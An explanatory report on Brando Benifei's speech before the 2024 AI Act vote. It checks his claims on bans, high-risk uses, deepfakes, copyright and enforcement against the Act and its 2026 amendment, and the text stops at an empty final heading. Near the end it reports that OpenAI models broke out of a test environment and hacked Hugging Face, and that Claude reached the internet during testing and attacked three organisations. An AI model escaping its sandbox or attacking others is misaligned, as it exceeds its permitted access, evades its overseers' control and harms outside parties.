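# Brando Benifei's speech to the European Parliament before the AI Act vote, March 2024

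## What was Parliament debating, and what was Benifei's part in it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions on others and leaves the great majority unrestricted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. Before it could become law, both the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, had to approve it. Parliament held its final debate on the agreed text on 12 March 2024 in Strasbourg and adopted it the next day by 523 votes to 46. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the bill through Parliament, opened the debate and spoke again near its end.

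Benifei, born in La Spezia in 1986, has sat in Parliament since 2014 for Italy's Democratic Party, part of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group. By 2023, he led his party's delegation and sat on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, according to the European Commission's short profile *Brando Benifei*. He now coordinates his group's work on trade and chairs Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, according to the S&D Group's *BENIFEI Brando*.

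A rapporteur is the member a committee puts in charge of a bill, who drafts Parliament's position, negotiates it with "shadow rapporteurs" from the other political groups, and then leads Parliament's side in talks with the Council. The AI Act had two co-rapporteurs because two committees shared it. Benifei acted for the Internal Market Committee, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, acted for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. In his speech on 12 March, Benifei was therefore asking colleagues to vote for a deal he had helped negotiate.

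### From the 2021 proposal to the March 2024 vote

The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council agreed its own version unanimously on 6 December 2022. Both dates come from the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note written to prepare for the negotiations. The Council's version narrowed the definition of an AI system and explicitly excluded national security, defence and military uses, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an online history of the bill.

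Parliament took longer. Tudorache recalled in the March debate that the shadow rapporteurs and their teams had drafted more than 3,000 amendments and then had to reduce them to one mandate, the list of changes Parliament's negotiators would ask for. The two committees backed a draft in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The full Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

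It was an ambitious list. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of the June vote, members wanted:

- a longer list of bans, including one on real-time remote biometric identification in public places (identifying people at a distance as they pass, for example by live facial recognition in a street);
- duties for general-purpose AI, the technology behind ChatGPT;
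- an independent EU body, the AI Office, to help apply the law consistently.

They also wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment, a check on how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights.

Negotiations began the same day. The EU settles most laws in "trilogues", closed meetings of Parliament, Council and Commission, and the AI Act went through several between June and December 2023. In *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023), a statement dated 8 December, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said the last one took 37 hours. In the March debate he gave the figure as 38 and told members it was the longest trilogue in the history of the EU institutions.

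Parliament's negotiators kept much of what they had asked for, including most of the extra bans, the impact assessment and stricter duties for the most powerful models, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the press release on the December deal. They compromised by letting police use live biometric identification for a short list of purposes, such as finding an abducted person, and by making the AI Office part of the Commission instead of an independent body.

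The deal still needed the approval of the member states' governments. In the weeks that followed, France and Germany were among those that pressed for looser requirements, according to *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe. The member states' ambassadors nevertheless approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament's two committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release of that day, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

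By March, members could in practice only accept or reject the whole deal, partly because of Parliament's own rules. Under Rule 59, as published by the European Parliament (2021), Parliament votes first on a provisional agreement with the Council, in a single vote on the whole text. A political group, or a set number of individual members, may ask for votes on amendments instead, but a majority has to agree. On 13 March, some members made such a request for another bill, on media freedom, and lost by 535 votes to 56, according to the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024). For the AI Act, the same document lists only the vote on the provisional agreement.

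The other reason was a promise from the Council. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the resolution that members adopted on 13 March, cites a letter of 2 February in which the Council's representative promised to approve Parliament's position. That promise depended on the agreed text. If Parliament had changed an article, the governments could have reopened negotiations, with European elections due in June. A defeat would not have ended the bill, since Rule 59 provides for a new deadline for amendments in that case, but it would have led to the same difficulty.

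So nobody who spoke on 12 March had much chance of changing the law. In June 2023, by contrast, members had voted on amendments about live biometric identification and rejected them, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported. In March 2024 members would vote on a provisional version, because the EU's lawyer-linguists, who check that a law means the same in every official language, had not finished, according to Agence Europe (2024).

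The Council approved the Act in May 2024, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It entered into force 20 days later, with its duties applying in stages. The original timetable gave six months for the bans, 12 for the rules on general-purpose models, 24 for most of the rest and up to 36 for high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council have since postponed parts of it through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI" (the 2026 amendment). Negotiators agreed on the amendment's text in May 2026, and the Council again prepared a letter promising to accept Parliament's position if members adopted that text, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

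### How the Act sorts AI

The duties under the Act depend mostly on what people use an AI system for, and they increase with the risk of that use. The examples below come mainly from the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an official summary of the adopted text.

Prohibited practices, the uses that Article 5 bans, are at the top. Some of the bans have exceptions. For instance, an employer may not use AI to infer the emotions of staff at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

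High-risk systems are legal if they meet set requirements. A system counts as high-risk because of the product it is part of or the purpose it serves, such as filtering job applications. It must keep logs, be appropriately accurate and allow human oversight, and its risks must be assessed and reduced. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, as a firm does when it chooses staff with a job application filter. Certain deployers must also carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment.

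The next risk level down covers uses whose main danger is that people will not know what they are looking at. The Act mostly requires disclosure for these, so anyone who publishes a deepfake, such as a fabricated video of a politician, must label it as artificial. Everything else counts as minimal risk. A spam filter, for example, needs no special permission under the Act, though other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, still apply to it.

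General-purpose AI models fit badly into this scheme because they have no single use. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants. So the Act has separate rules for these models. All providers must, among other things, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk" in the Act), must also test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. The AI Office supervises these models.

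### The debate and Benifei's two turns

The speakers followed Parliament's customary order. Benifei opened, Tudorache came next, and Eva Maydell and Axel Voss then spoke for two of the committees that had given opinions on the bill. Breton replied for the Commission, followed by more committee and group speakers and then five members from the floor. Breton answered briefly, Benifei and Tudorache closed, and the chair announced that the vote would take place the following day. The Council's seats were empty, and Tudorache said he would have thanked its representatives if they had been there. Time ran short because Breton had overrun and the chair had given the group speakers extra minutes to make up for it. Seán Kelly, an Irish member of the centre-right European People's Party group, protested that he had sat through the whole debate without getting a turn.

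Benifei spoke in Italian, and the European Parliament's verbatim record prints each speech in its original language. He began by announcing the world's first binding law on AI and listed what he thought it achieved: bans that would apply by the end of the year, checks on AI in sensitive fields such as medicine and justice, information for workers, marking of deepfakes and protection for copyright holders. He then discussed applying the law through the new AI Office and voluntary early compliance, and looked ahead to further legislation on AI at work. In a shorter closing speech, he thanked Breton, recalled that Parliament had stood firm on the safety of the most powerful models, and argued that regulation alone would not put Europe in the lead. He said Europe also needed a completed capital markets union, joint investment, research and shared supercomputers. He criticised the Italian government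 of Giorgia Meloni for announcing laws and committees on AI without yet committing money.

Many English readers will know the speech only from four sentences in the European Parliament's press release of 13 March, *Artificial Intelligence Act: MEPs adopt landmark law*. The sentences condense Benifei's opening remarks and include nothing from his closing ones. Each differs from the Italian, although the press office put them in quotation marks and introduced them as what he said during the debate.

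The quotation's opening, about the world's first binding law, is faithful enough, but it omits that Benifei also credited the law with supporting innovation and competitiveness. Baccini (2024) kept that part in *Innovation, transparency, and risk*, a report from Strasbourg for the news site Eunews. In the quotation's next sentence, unacceptable practices are banned "thanks to Parliament". Benifei did say this, but he also named the practices and gave a date, the end of 2024. Very little in the sentence can be checked without those details.

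The line about the AI Office changes the meaning more. In the press release, the Office will help companies comply with the rules "before they enter into force". In the Italian, Benifei said that the Office was being built and that "we" would have to support institutions as well as businesses in complying voluntarily before the rules became fully mandatory. He was talking about a longer period, since the Act entered into force in August 2024 but most of its duties were to apply only months or years later. The final sentence is also firmer than the original. The English has "We ensured" that human beings and European values are at the centre of AI's development, where Benifei had described this as the vision for which Parliament's team negotiated.

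A third version came from his own political group. In the S&D Group's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality, thanks to S&Ds*, a statement issued on the day of the vote, Benifei listed the same bans as in the chamber, on predicting crimes, on inferring ethnicity, religion or politics from biometric data, and on recognising emotions at work and in education. In the debate he had thanked Parliament and praised its negotiators for staying united across party lines, but in the statement the bans were "thanks to the S&Ds". He also told Parliament that employers would have to inform workers and involve the unions when they used AI, whereas in the statement both workers and unions are only informed. Involving unions requires more than informing them, so on a point like this only the Italian record can settle what he claimed in the chamber.

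## What did Benifei say about banned and high-risk uses, and was it accurate?

According to the European Parliament's record of the speech, Benifei said that three practices, involving emotions, biometric data and crime prediction, would be illegal by the end of 2024. Article 5 of the Act does ban all three, but it also contains exceptions that he left out, and these change his claim about crime prediction considerably.

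### The three bans

The ban on emotion recognition comes closest to what Benifei said. Article 5(1)(f) bans the practice at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the current Act. Elsewhere it is legal, but a shop that reads customers' faces for signs of irritation would be using a high-risk system and would have to meet the duties that apply to one.

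The ban on inferring traits from biometric data (measurements of the body or of behaviour, such as a facial image) is wider than Benifei said. He named ethnicity, religion and politics, but Article 5(1)(g) also covers trade union membership, philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. He did not mention that it exempts "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". People could disagree about how much this phrase allows the police to do.

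Benifei's claim about crime was his least precise. He said that an algorithm would not be able to predict whether a specific person will commit a crime, in violation of the presumption of innocence. Article 5(1)(d) bans such predictions only when they rest solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality. If police software scores how likely a man is to commit a burglary using only his age, his address and a personality test, it is illegal. If it also draws on evidence about his past offences, it is probably a high-risk system, which the police may use under conditions. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes this kind of tool. Benifei may have meant the presumption of innocence as the limit on the ban, but his listeners could not have inferred the "solely" condition from it.

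He credited Parliament with these bans, which is fair but incomplete. Parliament's June 2023 position was stricter and would also have banned emotion recognition by police and border guards, and crime prediction based on a person's location or past offences. The negotiations narrowed the wording. Benifei's examples also left out live facial recognition, the ban with the longest exceptions, which other members attacked later in the debate.

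Benifei was wrong by about a month on when the bans would apply. They were due six months after the Act entered into force, so it had to be in force by about the end of June 2024 for them to apply that year. This was a reasonable guess in March, but the last formal steps took until July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the 2026 amendment. The bans applied from 2 February 2025.

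Authorities could not enforce the bans until 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. The analysis described enforcement power as scattered among many national authorities. The Commission published guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, but the guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

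### Workers and unions

Benifei next said that employers would always have to inform workers, and involve the unions, when they use AI. The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the relevant rule, Article 26(7), which requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

The word "always" is therefore wrong. In employment, Annex III covers systems used to recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personality, or monitor and evaluate performance. An employer does not have to notify staff under this article if it gives them a chatbot for drafting emails, or if it uses shift-planning software that takes no account of individual behaviour or traits.

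"Involved" is too strong as well. Article 26(7) requires the employer to inform the representatives, but not to consult them, wait for a reply or negotiate. In some firms the representatives will be a works council rather than a union. Article 2(11) allows member states to keep or pass rules that are better for workers, and to encourage collective agreements that do the same. A union therefore keeps any say over new technology that it has under national law, though the AI Act itself does not grant one.

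Even the weaker duty has not taken effect yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to *Article 26*, a page on the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### Medicine, justice, work and elections

Benifei then said that the final text reduced risks in the most sensitive areas: medicine, the administration of justice, workplaces and democratic procedures. It did so through conformity checks on the quality and suitability of data, on cybersecurity and on human control.

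Those requirements are in the Act. Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. Article 15 requires protection against attacks, including attempts to corrupt the training data. The four areas he named are also correct, although the Act regulates only particular uses within each. The table shows the main uses, who checks the systems before they go on sale, and when the duties start, as amended in 2026.

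| High-risk use | Who checks it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices that already need outside assessment | An outside body | 2 August 2028 |
| Ranking emergency patients by urgency | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping judges to research or apply the law | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
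| Influencing how people vote | The provider | 2 December 2027 |

For most of these uses, the provider does the "conformity check" itself. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which means the provider verifies its own quality management, examines its own technical documentation and declares that the system complies. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may also check itself if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to do such checks.

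National authorities can demand proof that a self-checked system complies, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. But before any self-check, Article 6(3) lets the provider decide for itself that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

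### The software that ranks CVs

Benifei's most concrete promise was to end AI that systematically discriminates against women or non-white people when it selects CVs. He said these were cases "that we know".

Suppose a private logistics company buys software that ranks job applicants. The developer trained it on ten years of decisions by firms that mostly hired white men, and it has learned to rank similar applicants highest. Ranking people on their personal qualities is almost certainly profiling, so the developer cannot claim that the software falls outside the high-risk category.

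The developer is the provider and has the heavier duties. It must examine the training data for bias that could lead to illegal discrimination and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce it. It must test the system before sale and, where appropriate, tell buyers how well it performs for particular groups. To find out whether the ranking disadvantages non-white applicants, the developer may need data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a allows it to use such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, such as artificial records, would not be enough. The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It then carries out the conformity check itself.

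The logistics company is the deployer. Under Article 26 it must follow the instructions, put a competent person with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor the results and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the ranking endangers applicants' fundamental rights, it must stop using the software and alert the provider and the authorities.

A job applicant has fewer rights than the promise suggests. The company must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on her application. If it rejects her because of the system's output, Article 86 entitles her to an explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. The Act does not entitle her to a new ranking or to the job. For a remedy, she would mostly have to rely on equality law, which already prohibited employers from rejecting people for their sex or race.

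The duties of providers and deployers, including the duty to notify the applicant, start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed, so the applicant could hardly rely on it before then. Only the permission to use sensitive data to test for bias already applies, so that providers can prepare.

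Software already on the market may be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. The biased ranking tool could therefore still be on sale in 2028 without breaching the AI Act. Benifei's "enough" describes the law's aim, but the law itself requires providers of new systems to look for bias and take reasonable steps against it.

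In the same sentence, he said the law would protect patients from risks in the handling of their health data. The Act adds less protection here. High-risk systems must meet its cybersecurity requirements, but Article 2(7) leaves the protection of personal data to the EU's existing laws.

### Who has to assess the effect on rights

Towards the end of the speech, Benifei called the fundamental rights impact assessment essential if the users of AI were also to help reduce risks, though most users will never have to write one.

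Article 27 places the duty on public bodies and on private companies that provide public services. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples. The duty also applies to anyone who uses AI to judge whether people are creditworthy or to set prices for life and health insurance, which in practice mostly means banks and insurers. The logistics company with the CV software would not have to do an assessment, but a public hospital that bought the same software would. The hospital would not have to do one for the AI in its scanners, because Article 27 covers only the uses in Annex III. It also leaves out one of those uses, critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply.

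In the assessment, the deployer describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system could affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee the system, and what happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the national authority, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval. Since the 2026 amendment, a deployer that has already assessed the risks to personal data, as EU data protection law often requires, may refer to that earlier assessment or copy parts of it.

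### The directive on AI at work

Benifei told members that Europe would continue along this road with the "planned directives", for example on AI in the world of work. The word "planned" overstated the position, because in March 2024 the Commission had proposed no general directive on AI at work. Josianne Cutajar, a Maltese member of his group, was more cautious in a written statement attached to the debate. She said that much more legislation would be necessary in the next term, perhaps on AI in the workplace.

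By December 2026, no such directive was in force. The closest is the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024 and member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. It restricts how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo manage people by algorithm and, unlike the AI Act, requires them to consult workers' representatives about these systems. But it covers only people who work through digital platforms. In December 2025, Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workers in general. The Commission can refuse, but it must give its reasons.

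### What the 2026 amendment changed

Under the original timetable, the duties for the uses in Annex III would have started on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The amendment delayed the first by 16 months and the second by 12. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July, nine days before the first deadline. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the European People's Party group, had taken over Benifei's role as rapporteur for the Internal Market Committee. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act".

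The official reason for the delay, given in the European Union's recitals, is that the technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up national authorities and assessment systems. This argument has force, because a provider that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law. Without them, the maker of the CV software has to guess what "sufficiently representative" means. The maker of a biometric system can't check its own system and needs a notified body, and the system for approving those bodies is also behind schedule. Michael McNamara, the Irish co-rapporteur from the Renew group, defended the amendment as providing legal certainty while preserving the structure of the Act.

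But the delay harms people who had no part in causing it. An applicant rejected by biased software in 2027 has none of the protection that Benifei described, and providers have more time to put products on the market under the old rules. Companies that prepared for August 2026 gain no advantage over those that did not. It is also awkward that governments' slowness in setting up the enforcement authorities became a reason to postpone the law.

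The Commission had wanted a more flexible delay, with the duties starting 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas recounts. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may not be ready by then.

Some of the changes are permanent. AI in industrial machines, such as a system that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close, no longer falls directly under most of the Act's high-risk rules. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. Parliament had proposed the same treatment for every product law in that part of the Act, which would have covered medical devices, and therefore the first of Benifei's sensitive areas, but the final text limits it to machinery. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component",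 which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer qualifies unless its failure could endanger health or safety, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Employers who use AI were already required to do their best to ensure that staff understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

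The Act became stricter in one respect. Two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. One covers "nudifier" systems, which, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, produce realistic images, video or audio of that person's intimate parts or of that person in sexual activity. The other covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal included neither ban; Parliament and the Council each added bans of this kind in March 2026.

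These bans can cover a general image generator even if nobody designed it to make such material. Its provider breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training the system to refuse. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The nudifier ban does not cover cartoonish pictures or edits that expose no more of the body than the original did, such as a change of background.

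## What did Benifei say about general-purpose AI, transparency and enforcement?

Benifei said very little about general-purpose AI. He did not mention it or ChatGPT when he opened the debate, and he mentioned it in only one clause when he closed. According to the European Parliament's record, he thanked Breton for his work on subjects such as (in translation) "the safety of the most powerful models", where "we held firm". He did not say against whom, but he probably meant France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 proposed codes of conduct for these models instead of binding duties.

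Benifei had said more nine months earlier, in the debate of 13 June 2023 (European Parliament, *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). He presented a new chapter on "systems like ChatGPT", which the Commission's proposal had left out. The chapter was meant to make these systems more transparent and less likely to discriminate or produce illegal content. He opened that speech by mentioning warnings in the news that AI could wipe out humanity, and said they often came from Big Tech companies afraid of what they had created. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed such a warning two weeks before. Benifei replied that Europe had been working on the risks that already existed, not on speculative ones.

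### Two levels of rules for models

Breton said more about general-purpose AI in the March debate. He credited Parliament with the idea of regulating these models and described two levels of rules. All models would face "simple" transparency requirements, and powerful ones that could affect the whole EU market would face stricter requirements. He said this spared developers an excessive burden and helped the many small companies further down the chain.

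The first level matters most to those companies. If a start-up builds a tool for lawyers on OpenAI's model, Article 53 requires OpenAI to tell the start-up what the model can do and where it fails. OpenAI must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless their model is at the second level.

A model reaches the second level if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. This number measures the amount of computing used in training, so it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A provider may argue that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add a model under the threshold to the second level, for example because it has a great many users.

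Article 55 contains the stricter duties for this level. The provider must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and protect it against theft and attack.

Kim Van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the Act, wanted mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators, not only the largest. Her case is strongest for image generators. One that runs on a home computer is far below the threshold for mandatory testing, but it can be good enough to make fake nude pictures of a classmate, which the EU did not specifically ban until 2026. The argument against her proposal is cost, since university groups and small firms would have to run the same tests on models that mostly do nothing dangerous.

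Tudorache looked further ahead than Benifei and told members to prepare for artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI more intelligent than a human being. He said it would raise "even existential questions" to which the Act contained "a first answer". The Act never mentions artificial general intelligence, but Recital 110 gives his claim some support. The systemic risks it describes include models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Providers at the second level therefore have to look for such dangers, but the Act does not set a level of risk at which they must stop developing a model.

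### Deepfakes and watermarks

Benifei said "enough" to the indiscriminate use of deepfakes. Devices, he said, would recognise them directly through watermarking, which he described as invisible labelling.

Article 50 supports about half of this. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read, so that it is detectable as artificial. The article does not specify watermarks, and the marking has to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible. The article also does not require the makers of phones, browsers or messaging apps to look for the mark.

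OpenAI marks AI-generated content in two ways, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Content Credentials, a signed record of origin attached to the file, is lost if someone records the screen and shares the recording. SynthID, a watermark inside the content itself, is more likely to survive, but only software built to detect it will find it. On a phone without that software, a fake video of a politician sent to a group chat looks like any other video.

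Published deepfakes are also supposed to carry a label, but the duty is lighter for satire and art. It applies only to deployers, and someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes does not count as one. A teenager who fakes a video of a teacher as a joke therefore has no duty under the Act to label it.

The marking rule is an addition to the Commission's proposal, which required only the people using a system to disclose deepfakes. In June 2023, Benifei said he expected the negotiations to make watermarking more explicit, and they did.

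Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendment gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market, but systems launched since August had to comply from the start. Deployers got no extra time. 高 reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code of practice on marking and labelling.

### Copyright

Benifei also said "enough" to the use of copyrighted content without protection for its owners. He argued that creators have a right to recognition of the economic value of their work, and that the law must protect this right in AI development too.

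Article 53 does not give a novelist the right to be paid when a provider trains AI on her book. It requires the provider to have a policy for complying with existing EU copyright law. Under a 2019 directive, companies may generally copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. If the novelist's publisher has opted out in a form that software can read, the provider must respect that. If nobody has opted out, the provider may be able to train on her book without asking or paying, although lawyers still dispute how far the directive covers the training of generative AI.

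The public summary of training content could help an author find out whether a provider used her book, but it describes only the main collections of data and need not list every work. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only cursory information or none. That month, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with the copyright rules.

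### Voluntary compliance and the code of practice

Benifei's only remarks on applying the law were about support for early, voluntary compliance. The Commission already had a scheme for this, the AI Pact, which Breton said more than 350 organisations had joined. In June 2023, Benifei had supported the pact on condition that nobody tried to use it as a substitute for binding rules. He did not repeat that condition in March 2024, but within a year he was in a dispute over a very similar issue.

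The dispute was about the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out in detail how providers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

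Benifei tried to influence the AI Code of Practice from the start. ANSA's *AI Office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reported that in July 2024 he and other members asked the AI Office to involve civil society and academics as well as companies. In February 2025, he told the Internal Market Committee that he still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

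Benifei went further in March 2025. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now responsible, that the draft code made it "suddenly entirely voluntary" to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The signatories had negotiated the Act, Carme Artigas for the Council, so they could say with some authority that this "was never the intention".

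Their legal argument in the letter was that the drafters had confused which providers have the stricter duties with which risks those providers must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether its provider has those duties. Once a provider has them, they argued, it must assess every systemic risk, and the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. It does, but it also limits the term to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Much smaller models can also produce sexist job advertisements, so the drafters could reasonably doubt whether that kind of discrimination qualifies. The negotiators also agreed to those words, so their memory of what they intended does not settle the point.

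The final code, published in July 2025, only partly satisfied them. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. When they look for further risks, they must consider threats to fundamental rights, among other things. This nearly reverses the priorities of Benifei's June 2023 speech, in which he treated discrimination as an existing risk and uncontrolled AI as a speculative one.

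Benifei's public verdict on the general-purpose AI code of practice was mixed. He and Michael McNamara, who together chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, called the code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). Benifei also said that providers had won important concessions and had "no excuse not to uphold the Code", according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But both men joined a group of members who accused the Commission of allowing late changes that weakened risk assessment and public transparency. The group complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

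OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

### Fines and who imposes them

Benifei did not mention fines, although they are a large part of the difference between the Act and the voluntary schemes he described. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish member of his group, mentioned penalties and hoped the AI Office would be the first step towards an agency that could impose them on big technology companies.

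National authorities enforce most of the Act. The Commission, through the AI Office, alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can also supervise a system built on such a model when the same company makes both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

| Breach | Main enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
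| Breaking the high-risk or transparency rules | National authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | National authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose models | The Commission | €15 million or 3% |

The maximum is whichever figure is higher, except that national authorities must apply the lower one to small companies. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% comes to €300 million.

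The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or take it off the market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator.

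These are strong powers for a small staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight national governments had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline had been August 2025.

### The first use of the powers

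The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Besides the copyright questions, the office asked how developers of the most advanced models prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request gets a second one, and can be fined if it ignores that too.

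In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to 高. He was much tougher on the Office than he had been in March 2024.

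The Commission also took a harder tone. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the Commission questioned both companies about the attacks. It later asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, what the companies had changed, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

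Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development", which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission could also argue that a company already selling powerful models must manage the risks of its internal work. In the March 2024 debate, Kosma Złotowski, speaking for the European Conservatives and Reformists, listed the research exemption among his group's successes.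 Nobody in the debate asked what would happen if a model under test attacked someone outside the laboratory.

### Investment

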